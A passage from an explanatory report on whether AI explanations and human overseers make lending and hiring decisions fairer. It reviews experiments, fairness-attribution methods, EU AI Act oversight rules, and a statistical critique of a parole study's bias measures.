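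However, pay accounts for only a small part of the skipping. More than half of the participants declined the explanation, but the two pay groups differed by about ten percentage points at most. Many people with no money at stake must therefore have skipped it too, perhaps because they weren't curious or wanted to finish. The bonuses were also tiny. According to Altiorem, the fixed payment was $0.50 and the one tied to repayment was $1.00. A loan officer whose yearly bonus depends on defaults has a much stronger motive to skip the explanation, but could also lose their job if the bank is caught discriminating.

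### Overriding out of objection

Participants who learned that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female were more likely to override it. Altiorem reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies that the override rate rose from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three quarters of the people who saw the penalty therefore still followed the advice.

Participants seem to have overridden the AI because they objected to the use of race and gender, even if they thought its prediction was sound. Chan paid them for accurate estimates of the borrowers' future performance, and according to Altiorem, the effect on overrides stayed the same after accounting for these estimates.

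Such overrides make the allocation more equal, but few are likely to be corrective. If the AI's figures are accurate, fewer than one in ten high-risk borrowers would repay. A discriminatory model may overstate the risk for the people it penalises, but the penalty would have to multiply the odds of default by nine to turn a true risk of 50% into a predicted 90%. The gender weight in Ana's example multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and removing a penalty of that size would lower a 90% risk only to 79%.

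The result differs from the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which participants who saw the gender bars accepted fewer women. One likely reason is that Goyal and colleagues asked whether an applicant would repay, whereas Chan asked who should receive the money, so participants could decide that a lender shouldn't count gender even if it predicts default. Overriding the advice was also easier to justify in Chan's experiment because funding the second borrower took nothing away from the first, whereas an employer with one vacancy can't hire one candidate without rejecting the other.

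Participants also judged other people's decisions and could pay one cent for every dollar they removed from a decision-maker's bonus. According to Altiorem, they took away 13.3% of the earnings of people whose pay depended on repayment and who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. Skipping the explanation may ease an officer's conscience, but it seems to do little to prevent others from blaming the officer.

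### What an explanation is worth to someone with other information

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants guessed whether a past applicant, whom the AI had labelled high risk, had repaid a loan. They could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the explanation at that price. It was therefore best for participants to bid exactly what the explanation was worth to them, because their bid affected whether they bought it but not the price.

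Each participant in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) bid twice, according to the study's registration. Before the second bid, they read in a private note that a two-year gap in the applicant's employment came from an accredited training programme. The AI had been trained on records in which such gaps usually meant a dismissal.

The note should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose Ana has such a gap and the model labels her high risk. An officer who assumes the worst about the gap will expect her to default whichever feature caused the label, so the explanation can't change the officer's guess. An officer who knows about the training should distrust the label if the gap caused it and trust it otherwise. Suppose both cases are equally likely, and people like Ana repay 70% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Without the explanation, the informed officer does best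 to guess "default" and is right 55% of the time. With it, the officer can guess "repay" in the first case and "default" in the second, and is right 75% of the time.

Participants' bids moved the other way. According to the Harvard summary, bids fell by 25.6% after people read the note, and rose by 23.7% only when Chan had walked people through the logic. Everyone made the two bids in the same order, so part of the fall may reflect waning interest in an offer people had already seen. But the guided participants' bids rose despite that order. The guidance may have raised bids partly by hinting that the explanation was worth buying, but people do seem to need help seeing how the explanation combines with what they already know.

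This combination is one of the more promising routes to corrective overrides. An officer who knows why a feature is misleading for a particular applicant has a reason to override the recommendation for that applicant but not for others. The experiment did not involve race or gender, so it did not show whether such overrides would also make decisions more equal.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

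Online participants who earn a dollar may behave differently from people who hire and lend for a living. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, therefore recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, built the experiment in three steps:

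1. They asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.
2. They trained models to predict who would do well on each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" models also used gender and nationality.
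3. They showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked whom to hire or lend to. They paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Both groups with an AI saw explanations. The researchers used LIME to work out how each feature influenced the recommendation, and the screen showed a grade for each characteristic beside the applicant's overall grade. With the generic AI, a professional might see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". The researchers also warned the generic AI group in advance that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Since nobody had an AI without explanations or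 a generic AI without the warning, the study can't isolate the effect of the explanations or the warning.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of being chosen when the other characteristics were the same:

| Group | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
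|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Preference for women disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, but they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than the group without one. The Joint Research Centre's accounts of this result differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) described overseers who largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either AI.

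The generic AI's influence was weak but still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. It favored the man whenever a man and a woman competed, and a small, consistent influence over thousands of choices can reverse an overall preference that is not strong.

The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI. It was right about 91% or 92% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI, although these figures may be too high because the researchers did not use a separate test set. Anyone paid based on an applicant's performance could see gender as useful information, just as the bidders in the rental experiment could see race as useful.

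The warning didn't prevent the discrimination, though it may have reduced it somewhat, as disclosure did for participants who were given explanations in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

### The overseer's own bias

Before the professionals saw any applicants, Gaudeul and colleagues asked them which characteristics mattered and which type of person they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. Overall, 60% preferred German applicants and 51% preferred men, although the group without an AI later favoured women.

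Professionals who had stated a preference for Germans chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI. The researchers had worried that a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral baseline to adjust, but they found no sign of this.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But a manager who prefers men will often make the same choice as an AI that favors men, even without looking at its advice, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that agreement made the AI more persuasive. The parallel results across the three groups suggest that the AI's grades and the person's own preferences affected the choice separately.

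If so, a lender that removes gender from its model removes one source of bias and leaves the other. The fair AI was fair only in that it did not use gender or nationality. It did use income, which could still have carried some information about gender. The researchers had first tried bias-correction software, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once.

In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether its advice and their own decisions had turned out well. These 13 volunteers may not represent the whole sample, but their account fits Chan's finding that people paid for the lender's success are less eager to learn how the AI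 reached its prediction.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk uses, so the Act would cover Ana's lender if it operated in the EU.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions tools for interpreting the output but does not prescribe feature attributions. Under Article 26, the organisation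 that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under Article 86, someone who receives a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ana could therefore ask the lender for an explanation, regardless of what the loan officer saw.

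Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The date for hiring and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards for showing compliance were lacking. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by then.

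| Provision | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form than before |
| Article 4a | Organisations may in exceptional cases process sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Applies, but creates no duty to look for bias |
| Article 14 | High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit |
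| Article 26 | Organisations must assign trained overseers with authority | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| Article 86 | Affected people can request an explanation | Not among the postponed articles, but its practical effect is unclear |

Article 86 applies from the general starting date, 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amending law also exempts systems that were on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption extends to Article 86, so it is doubtful whether someone in Ana's position could enforce the right today against a lender with an existing system. Under the exemption, a private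 lender could also keep using an older model after December 2027 without meeting Article 14.

Gaudeul and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation contains a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank can therefore have a legal reason to involve a person in lending decisions well before Article 14 sets standards for what that person must be able to do.

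### Whether overseers can do what the law expects

Article 14 is based on the assumption that people who understand an AI system, know about automation bias and can override the system will reduce the risk of discrimination. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how the AI graded each characteristic, knew that it might lead them to discriminate, and could choose either applicant. The discriminatory AI still biased their choices against women. They had little training with the system and made only 12 choices each, so a well-prepared overseer might do better, but the experiment does not support the idea that information and authority are enough.

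It also casts doubt on treating automation bias as the main danger. The professionals relied on the AI too little to benefit from it, and their own preferences influenced the outcome whichever AI they had. Warning such professionals against over-reliance could make them override a fair system more often, which would give their preferences more influence.

Where automation bias does occur, explanations can make it worse. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, because the explanations made all advice more persuasive. With effects of this size, explanations improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, but they help less for groups for which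 the AI is less accurate. If the AI were right for 90% of men and 70% of women, and explanations had the same effects for both, accuracy would rise by 3.4 points for men and 1.6 for women. The experiment did not measure fairness, so this example only illustrates how explanations could raise average accuracy for both groups and still widen the gap between them.

The best evidence in the law's favour is a field experiment with loan officers by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Officers who were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically made more accurate and fairer decisions than when they accepted them automatically. The improvement in both suggests that the officers did more than shift errors from one group to another, which is close to the aim of Article 14. The result may differ from the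 Joint Research Centre's because of the encouragement, the officers' experience with real borrowers or the AI they used. Without an experiment that varies these separately, it would be rash to expect the same gain at every bank that warns its staff about automation bias.

Chan's results point to a simpler gap in the law. Article 14 requires a system to make oversight possible but doesn't ensure that an officer opens the explanation. A bank could show explanations by default so that officers can't leave them unopened, though they could still ignore them. It could also stop tying bonuses to repayment alone, which would weaken officers' motive to ignore the explanations.

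Article 86 could put some outside pressure on the officer, who might take more care over the reasons for a decision knowing that Ana may ask for them. Chan's participants were also willing to punish people who had chosen not to know. But an explanation of one decision doesn't show whether the model treats women worse than men, and neither Article 14 nor Article 86 entitles Ana to a comparison of the model's results for women and men.

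## Explanations that report a model's bias between groups

A *fairness explanation* compares groups, which the attribution on Ana's file does not do. It shows how much each feature contributes to a measure of the model's disparity, such as the gap in approval rates. The bias disclosure in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues described a gap in words but didn't divide it among features. *Raising User Awareness of Bias-Leakage via Proxies in AI Models* (Daish, Roach and Dix, 2023) proposed showing decision-makers how bias enters a model through proxies, and members of the same research group later tested a chart of this kind on parole decisions. They reported fairer decisions, but chance could have produced most or all of the improvement.

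### Dividing a disparity among features

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, adapted the Shapley value to this purpose. SHAP divides one prediction among the features, while their method divides the difference between two groups' average predictions. If a model's score is a simple sum, like the score of Ana's lender before the logistic function, each feature's share works out as

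$$\text{share}_i = w_i\,(\bar{x}_{i,\text{men}} - \bar{x}_{i,\text{women}})$$

Here *w* is the feature's weight, and the two averages are the feature's means among men and among women. For gender, the share is −0.9 × (0 − 1) = +0.90. If men ask for loans that are on average half a standard deviation larger than women's, the loan amount's share is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20. The loan amount counted heavily against Ana, who wanted an unusually large loan, but across all applicants it narrows the gap between men and women.

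The features' shares add up to the whole disparity, which makes bias harder to hide. Begley and colleagues retrained a model that predicts high incomes in census data so that sex no longer influenced its output. The share for sex fell to zero, but the shares for marital status and family relationship rose. The difference between men's and women's predicted chances of a high income fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the original and retrained models agreed on more than 98% of test cases.

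Dividing a disparity among features doesn't explain how it arises, because it ignores possible causal links between the features, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If women have shorter credit histories because they took time off work, a chart with separate bars for credit history and employment gaps won't show the connection.

### Fair permutation importance

Shuffling offers a simpler way to find out which features matter. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish and colleagues describe a version that they call fair permutation importance:

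1. Choose a fairness score *S*, such as the true positive rate for men minus the true positive rate for women. (In lending, this rate is the share of people who would repay whom the model approves.)
2. Shuffle one feature's values among all the applicants, leave everything else alone and run the same model again.
3. Recompute the fairness score.
4. Repeat this *K* times, average the results and subtract the average from the original score.

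For feature *j*, with *S*<sub>kj</sub> as the score after shuffle *k*, the importance is

$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

Ana's lender approved 40 of the 50 men who would repay and 30 of the 50 women, so *S* is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. Five shuffles of each feature might give these results:

| Feature shuffled | *S* after each shuffle | Average | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
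| Woman | 4, 2, 0, 6, −2 | 2 | +18 |
| Loan amount | 26, 22, 24, 28, 20 | 24 | −4 |
| Health-care occupation | 20, 18, 22, 20, 20 | 20 | 0 |

The +18 means the gap is 18 points wider with the real gender column than with a scrambled one. The −4 means the gap is four points narrower with the real loan amounts than with scrambled ones. Unlike Shapley shares, these numbers don't have to add up to *S*.

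A positive value means that a feature pushes the score in the men's favour, which doesn't always make the model less fair. If the model already favoured women, a feature with a positive value would bring the groups closer together. Other researchers reverse the subtraction, so a chart needs to state which convention it uses. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026), a negative value marks a feature that harms fairness.

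Shuffling can also close a gap by making the model worse. If shuffling people's incomes made the lender's decisions nearly random, men and women who would repay would have similar chances of approval. Income would then receive a large positive value even if it predicted repayment very well. Little and colleagues therefore show each feature's contribution to accuracy beside its contribution to fairness. In census data, weekly working hours both widened the gender gap and improved the predictions, so the fairness contribution alone is not enough to decide whether to keep that feature.

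### Correlated features

Shuffling one feature breaks its links with the others and can create records of people who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for them without having seen any. At Ana's lender, shuffling colleges would assign men to women's colleges.

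Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on ordinary importance scores, which measure accuracy, using simulated data in which they knew how much each feature mattered. When two features were strongly correlated, the scores for random forests and neural networks ranked them above three others that mattered just as much. The scores for a linear model kept the correct order because the model applies the same weights to improbable people as to real ones. The fairness version uses the same shuffles, so it could have the same problem.

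Correlation can also make a proxy look harmless. Suppose a model deducts a single point from applicants who attended a women's college, belong to a women's professional association, or both. If the two features are correlated, shuffling one leaves the deduction in place for many women because they still have the other. Each feature may then get a low importance score, although together they cause the whole gap between men's and women's scores. Shuffling both together would reveal this, but an analyst must first suspect that the features are related.

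Little and colleagues avoid the impossible applicants by retraining the model after each change, but retraining makes this second problem worse. A retrained model can shift its weight to another proxy, as the census model did when it stopped using sex. Comparing the census model before and after that change would attribute only 0.009 of the 0.193 gap to sex. One compromise is to shuffle a feature only among otherwise similar people, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this too can substantially understate the importance of correlated features.

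### The choice of fairness score

All these methods take the fairness score as given, and the choice can change the picture completely. Daish and colleagues give formulas for three scores. Applied to the 200 applicants at Ana's lender, they disagree even about whether there is a gap:

| Score | Men | Women | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| True positive rate plus true negative rate | 80% + 60% | 60% + 80% | 0 |
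| Positive predictive value | 67% | 75% | −8 |

The second score is meant to capture differences in both kinds of error, but it adds them with their signs, so the lender's harshness towards women who would repay cancels out its leniency towards men who would default. The third is the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. It is higher for women because the lender holds them to a stricter standard, so a reader who took a negative *S* as a sign of bias against men would get the direction of the bias wrong. In parole, where a positive prediction means denial, a lower value for one group means that a larger share of its denials are mistakes. SHAP's software guide *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* warns that treating fairness metrics as opaque can hide the value judgements behind them.

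People who build such systems are also influenced by the score they see. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 participants, most of whom had training or work experience in AI, which of three models they would use to flag toxic comments. Model A was a standard classifier. The researchers trained model B to give the same answer when only the identity mentioned in a sentence changed, and model C to be about equally accurate for different groups.

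| After seeing | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy by group | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Sentences with the identity swapped | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Results of their own tests | 38% | 46% | 17% |

B and C were almost equally good. Swapping the identity left B's answer unchanged for 74% of comments and C's for 72%, and their accuracy gaps between groups were 4.5 and 4.6 points. Yet half the participants preferred C on one screen and two thirds preferred B on the next. Everyone saw the screens in the same order, so some of the change in preference may come from practice or a wish to respond to the newest information.

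Participants also drew different conclusions from the group figures. Those who stayed with model A pointed out that it caught the most toxic comments about minorities. But it also flagged many harmless ones, and for one set of identity words it recognised only 59.5% of the non-toxic comments. Ashktorab and colleagues concluded that group accuracy figures alone don't make unfairness clear enough. However, their participants were choosing a model, while an officer with Ana's file has to decide about one person.

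### Bias charts in a parole task

Daish and colleagues tested bias charts on individual decisions. They recruited 48 people in the US, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Participants read prisoners' profiles, each with a photo and a criminal record, and decided whether to grant parole. A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who later reoffended or granted it to someone who didn't.

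The profiles came from the same Florida records that Dodge and colleagues had used. To remove the link between race and reoffending, the researchers used each criminal history in profiles of Black men, White men, Black women and White women. Half the people in every group had reoffended, so anyone who treated the groups differently was adding their own bias.

Each participant completed all three conditions, in varying order:

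| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Accuracy gap between Black and White candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

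The chart had a dashed line for the AI's overall racial bias, a bar for each feature's contribution and a pop-up note on the practical consequences. A short video explained how to read it. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

No real AI produced the advice or the charts. The researchers made the advice right exactly half the time for every group and filled the charts with random numbers, half showing high bias and half low. This gave them full control, but it also meant that the charts couldn't help people identify wrong recommendations. There was also no unfair advice to correct, because someone who followed every recommendation would have treated all the groups alike. The experiment could therefore show at most that charts about an AI's bias make people less biased themselves.

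Because the AI's advice was right half the time, the rates at which participants overrode wrong and right recommendations can be calculated from the published averages. Without the chart, participants overrode about 51% of the wrong recommendations and 32% of the right ones. With it, both rates were about two percentage points higher, at 53% and 34%. Neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI changed significantly.

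The group gaps, however, shrank by more than half between the first condition and the third. Daish and colleagues tested ten gaps, including those in denial rates and in both kinds of error, and found that seven differed significantly between the conditions. They concluded that fairness explanations significantly reduced bias compared with people deciding alone.

### The gaps that chance would produce

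The three conditions also differed in the number of decisions, which is a serious problem because of how the researchers measured bias. For each participant, they took the absolute difference in accuracy between two groups. In the first condition, a participant judged four men and four women, so one answer changed the gap by 25 percentage points. In the third condition, with 16 of each, one answer changed it by only about six points.

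Dropping the sign means that these accidents can't cancel out. Take a person with no bias at all who judges each case correctly with probability *p*, and let *m* be the number of cases per group. The average gap is

$$E|D| = \sum_{x=0}^{m}\sum_{y=0}^{m}\frac{|x-y|}{m}\,P(x)\,P(y) \;\approx\; 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi m}}$$

where *P(x)* is the binomial probability of getting *x* out of *m* cases right. With *p* at 60%, the exact averages are about 27, 19 and 14 points for the three conditions. The next table sets them beside the reported gaps. It also covers the share of reoffenders whom participants released, for which each person judged only half as many relevant cases (assuming that this happened 40% of the time).

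| Average gap, in points | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy, Black and White | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| **Accuracy, by chance alone** | **27** | **19** | **14** |
| Reoffenders released, men and women | 36.6 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| Reoffenders released, Black and White | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| **Reoffenders released, by chance alone** | **36** | **27** | **19** |

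An unbiased group of people would have produced almost the same results. Chance alone would also produce a standard deviation across participants in the racial gap in accuracy of about 22 points when people decide alone and 11 with the chart, and the reported figures are 22.1 and 9.8.

The accuracy gaps are a little smaller than the formula predicts. Differences in difficulty between cases could explain this. If people are right 80% of the time on half the cases and 40% on the other half, their average accuracy is still 60%, but their results vary less, and the predicted gap in the last condition drops from 13.7 to 12.5 points. The charts may also have had a small effect. If the gaps from the first condition had shrunk only because of the larger number of decisions, they would have ended at about 12.6 points for sex and 13.6 for race. The reported gaps are 1.6 and 2.5 points lower, differences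 of roughly one standard error.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had described this problem for audits of AI models, showing that common measures of group differences come out too high on average and that the excess grows as groups get smaller. Their remedy is to square the differences and subtract what chance would contribute. For people deciding alone in the parole task, chance contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* = 0.12, or 1,200 in squared percentage points. The reported means and standard deviations imply an average squared gap of about 1,130 for sex and 1,180 for race, so nothing remains after the subtraction. The participants may still have been biased, because with 48 people making eight decisions each, this method could easily miss a typical bias of 15 percentage points.

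Daish and colleagues considered the unequal numbers. They write that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the study and found the variability introduced by the design to be non-significant, but they don't say which measure they simulated. A simulation of average accuracy, or of gaps that keep their sign, would show no problem, because more decisions make those averages less variable without moving them up or down. For gaps without a sign, 48 unbiased people should show a drop of 13 points between the first and third conditions, with a standard error of about 3.5, so most simulations would have found a significant but false improvement. The researchers' strict correction for multiple tests doesn't fix this, because it guards against chance findings among many tests, while this error pushes all the results in the same direction.

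Dropping the sign was reasonable because if one participant favours men and another favours women by the same amount, the signed average is zero although both are biased. Without the sign, however, the method needs equal numbers of decisions or a correction for chance.

### Precision that is too low for the accuracy

The claim that the charts also improved performance has a different problem. It relies on precision (positive predictive value), which here is the share of parole denials that went to people who later reoffended. Average precision rose from 45.3% when people decided alone to 53.5% with advice and 62.8% with the chart, but accuracy stayed at about 60%.

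The first figure is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. When half the candidates are reoffenders, an accuracy of 60% means that participants denied parole to 20 percentage points more of the reoffenders than of the others. For example, denying it to 50% of reoffenders and 30% of the others gives a precision of 50/80, or 62.5%. The lowest possible precision is 100/180, or 56%, which comes from denying parole to 100% and 80%. This minimum applies to all decisions taken together. An average of participants' individual scores can be lower, because it gives someone who denied parole once the same weight as someone who denied it six times, but the first figure is ten points below the minimum, which is a large gap.

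Participants who never denied parole may be part of the explanation. Their precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) warns that mishandling such cases can make an evaluation misleading. If software recorded their precision as zero and they made up a quarter of the participants, an average of 60% would fall to 45%. Such participants would also become rarer with more decisions, so precision would seem to rise from one condition to the next even if behaviour didn't change. Daish and colleagues don't say how they scored these cases. The scoring matters even more for the gaps in precision between groups, since someone who denies parole to 30% of candidates has a 24% chance of denying it to none of four men.

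### What the parole experiment leaves standing

Average accuracy and agreement with the AI don't depend on the number of decisions in this way, so the finding that neither changed measurably still holds. The fall in usability ratings also holds, but making 32 decisions with a chart is more tiring than making eight without one, and the length may have annoyed people as much as the chart did. The experiment doesn't establish whether the charts can make decisions fairer.

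Using their existing data, Daish and colleagues could draw eight decisions at random from each condition, balanced in the same way, and recompute the gaps. They could also compare decisions within the last condition, where each participant saw 16 charts with high bias and 16 with low bias. If people treated Black and White candidates more equally when the chart showed high bias, the difference would be much harder to attribute to chance, because the numbers of charts are equal. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

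## What an explanation must tell people for their overrides to be fairer

Gendered words in the occupation task led people to override more recommendations but did not help them find the wrong ones. Based on that result, Schoeffer and colleagues propose that researchers judge explanations by their effect on final decisions and check whether a smaller disparity comes from corrective overrides or from an error shift. They also propose that designers start with a stated objective, such as more equal error rates, and then give people reliable cues that are relevant to it. The explanation doesn't have to describe the model's inner workings, because a loan officer might learn more from a list of facts the model never received.

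### Vague claims about fairness

All three researchers also worked on *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023), which sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness of some unspecified kind. Three others are that explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it. The remaining three are that explanations inform people's judgements of fairness, improve their perceptions of it, and help them apply their own ideas of what is fair.

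Deck and colleagues found many of these claims too vague. One article calls understanding a system's inner logic "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness", but a lender can count approvals and errors by group without understanding its model. Other claims lack a moral argument. Many articles treat any use of a protected feature as unfair, although the same test score can mean different things for applicants who could afford to retake the test and for those who could not. A third group overstates what the methods can do. Developers can reduce the importance an explanation displays for gender while making outcomes for women worse.

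The survey recommends naming the explanation method, the kind of fairness, the people who benefit and how the method is supposed to help them in any such claim. For Ana's lender, "explanations make lending fairer" might become "SHAP bars help loan officers turn away fewer women who would repay, by showing which refusals are wrong". This wording exposes the flaw, since SHAP bars don't show which refusals are wrong. The survey shares its authors with the occupation study, so it isn't independent support for their proposals, but its counterexamples don't depend on that study.

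### What makes a cue useful

Suppose that the lender's software recommends turning down 100 women, 30 of whom would in fact repay. Some piece of information on the files leads officers to override 60% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones. The table compares this cue with the same number of overrides made at random:

| Average result | With the cue | At random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 28.5 | 28.5 |
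| Wrong refusals corrected | 18 | 8.6 |
| Right refusals spoiled | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| Change in errors | −7.5 | +11.4 |

The parity ratio is the same in both columns, since the same number of women get loans.

The cue works because officers respond to it four times as often when the recommendation is wrong. One can calculate from this how likely an overridden recommendation is to have been wrong:

$$\text{odds of being wrong} = \frac{30}{70} \times \frac{60\%}{15\%} \approx 1.7$$

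An overridden refusal then has a 63% probability of being wrong, so these overrides correct more errors than they add. If only 10 in 100 refusals were wrong, the probability would be 31%, and the same cue would make decisions less accurate. A lender that loses more from a default than from refusing a good borrower also needs a stronger cue. If a default costs four times as much, officers in the first case would have to respond to the cue more than nine times as often when the refusal is wrong as when it is right.

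A bar for gender fails this test at Ana's lender. The deduction is 0.90 points on every woman's file, so the bar looks the same whether or not the refusal is a mistake. The deduction changed the recommendation for Ana, who scored −0.40, but not for a woman who scored −2. If the deduction has no basis in how women repay, the refused women who scored above −0.90 actually have a 50% to 71% chance of repaying, and most of those refusals are wrong. But to act on this, the officer would need to know that the deduction is baseless, which the attribution doesn't show.

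A warning about the whole group is limited in a different way because it doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Suppose the lender tells its officers that 30% of the AI's refusals of women are wrong, compared with 15% of its refusals of men. Without other information, officers would still do best to follow every refusal, since 70% of the refusals of women are right.

The warning is more useful when combined with a cue about the individual case. The cue above raises a refusal's chance of being wrong to 63% for a woman but only 41% for a man, so it would justify an override only for the woman. An officer who acted on this would demand stronger evidence from men, so the ban on considering gender in lending may rule out the most accurate use of a group warning.

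### Similar past cases

A similar past case could serve as such a cue. If the model misjudged the two applicants most like Ana, an officer has a reason to doubt its recommendation for her in particular.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted strangers' incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. The explanation was either a set of feature scores or two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. With feature scores, participants did no better than people working alone and followed wrong advice too often. With similar cases, they followed wrong advice less often and outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the similar cases interfered less with people's first impressions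 and showed them when a prediction was unreliable.

A larger experiment found no such benefit. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared feature scores, examples and a combination of both with advice without an explanation. None of the three improved reliance among the 274 participants. Participants relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

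Casolin and colleagues point out that thinking aloud may account for the difference, because it forces people to engage with what they see. Most of Chen's participants also had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Even their gains may have had little to do with spotting mistakes. Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* that examples in the income task made people more accurate than they were unaided only when the AI was right. The larger experiment is the better guide to how an ordinary loan officer with many files to review would behave, and it gives little reason to expect more corrective overrides.

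Chen's and Casolin's teams set out to study reliance, not fairness between groups. Showing people similar cases raises a further problem in lending, because a lender knows whether borrowers repaid only if it gave them a loan. If it has refused most women like Ana, the cases that would reveal its mistakes are missing from its records, and the closest case with a known outcome may not be very similar to hers.

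### Deciding before seeing the advice

A lender can also have officers assess Ana's application before they see the software's recommendation, so that they have their own view to compare with it.

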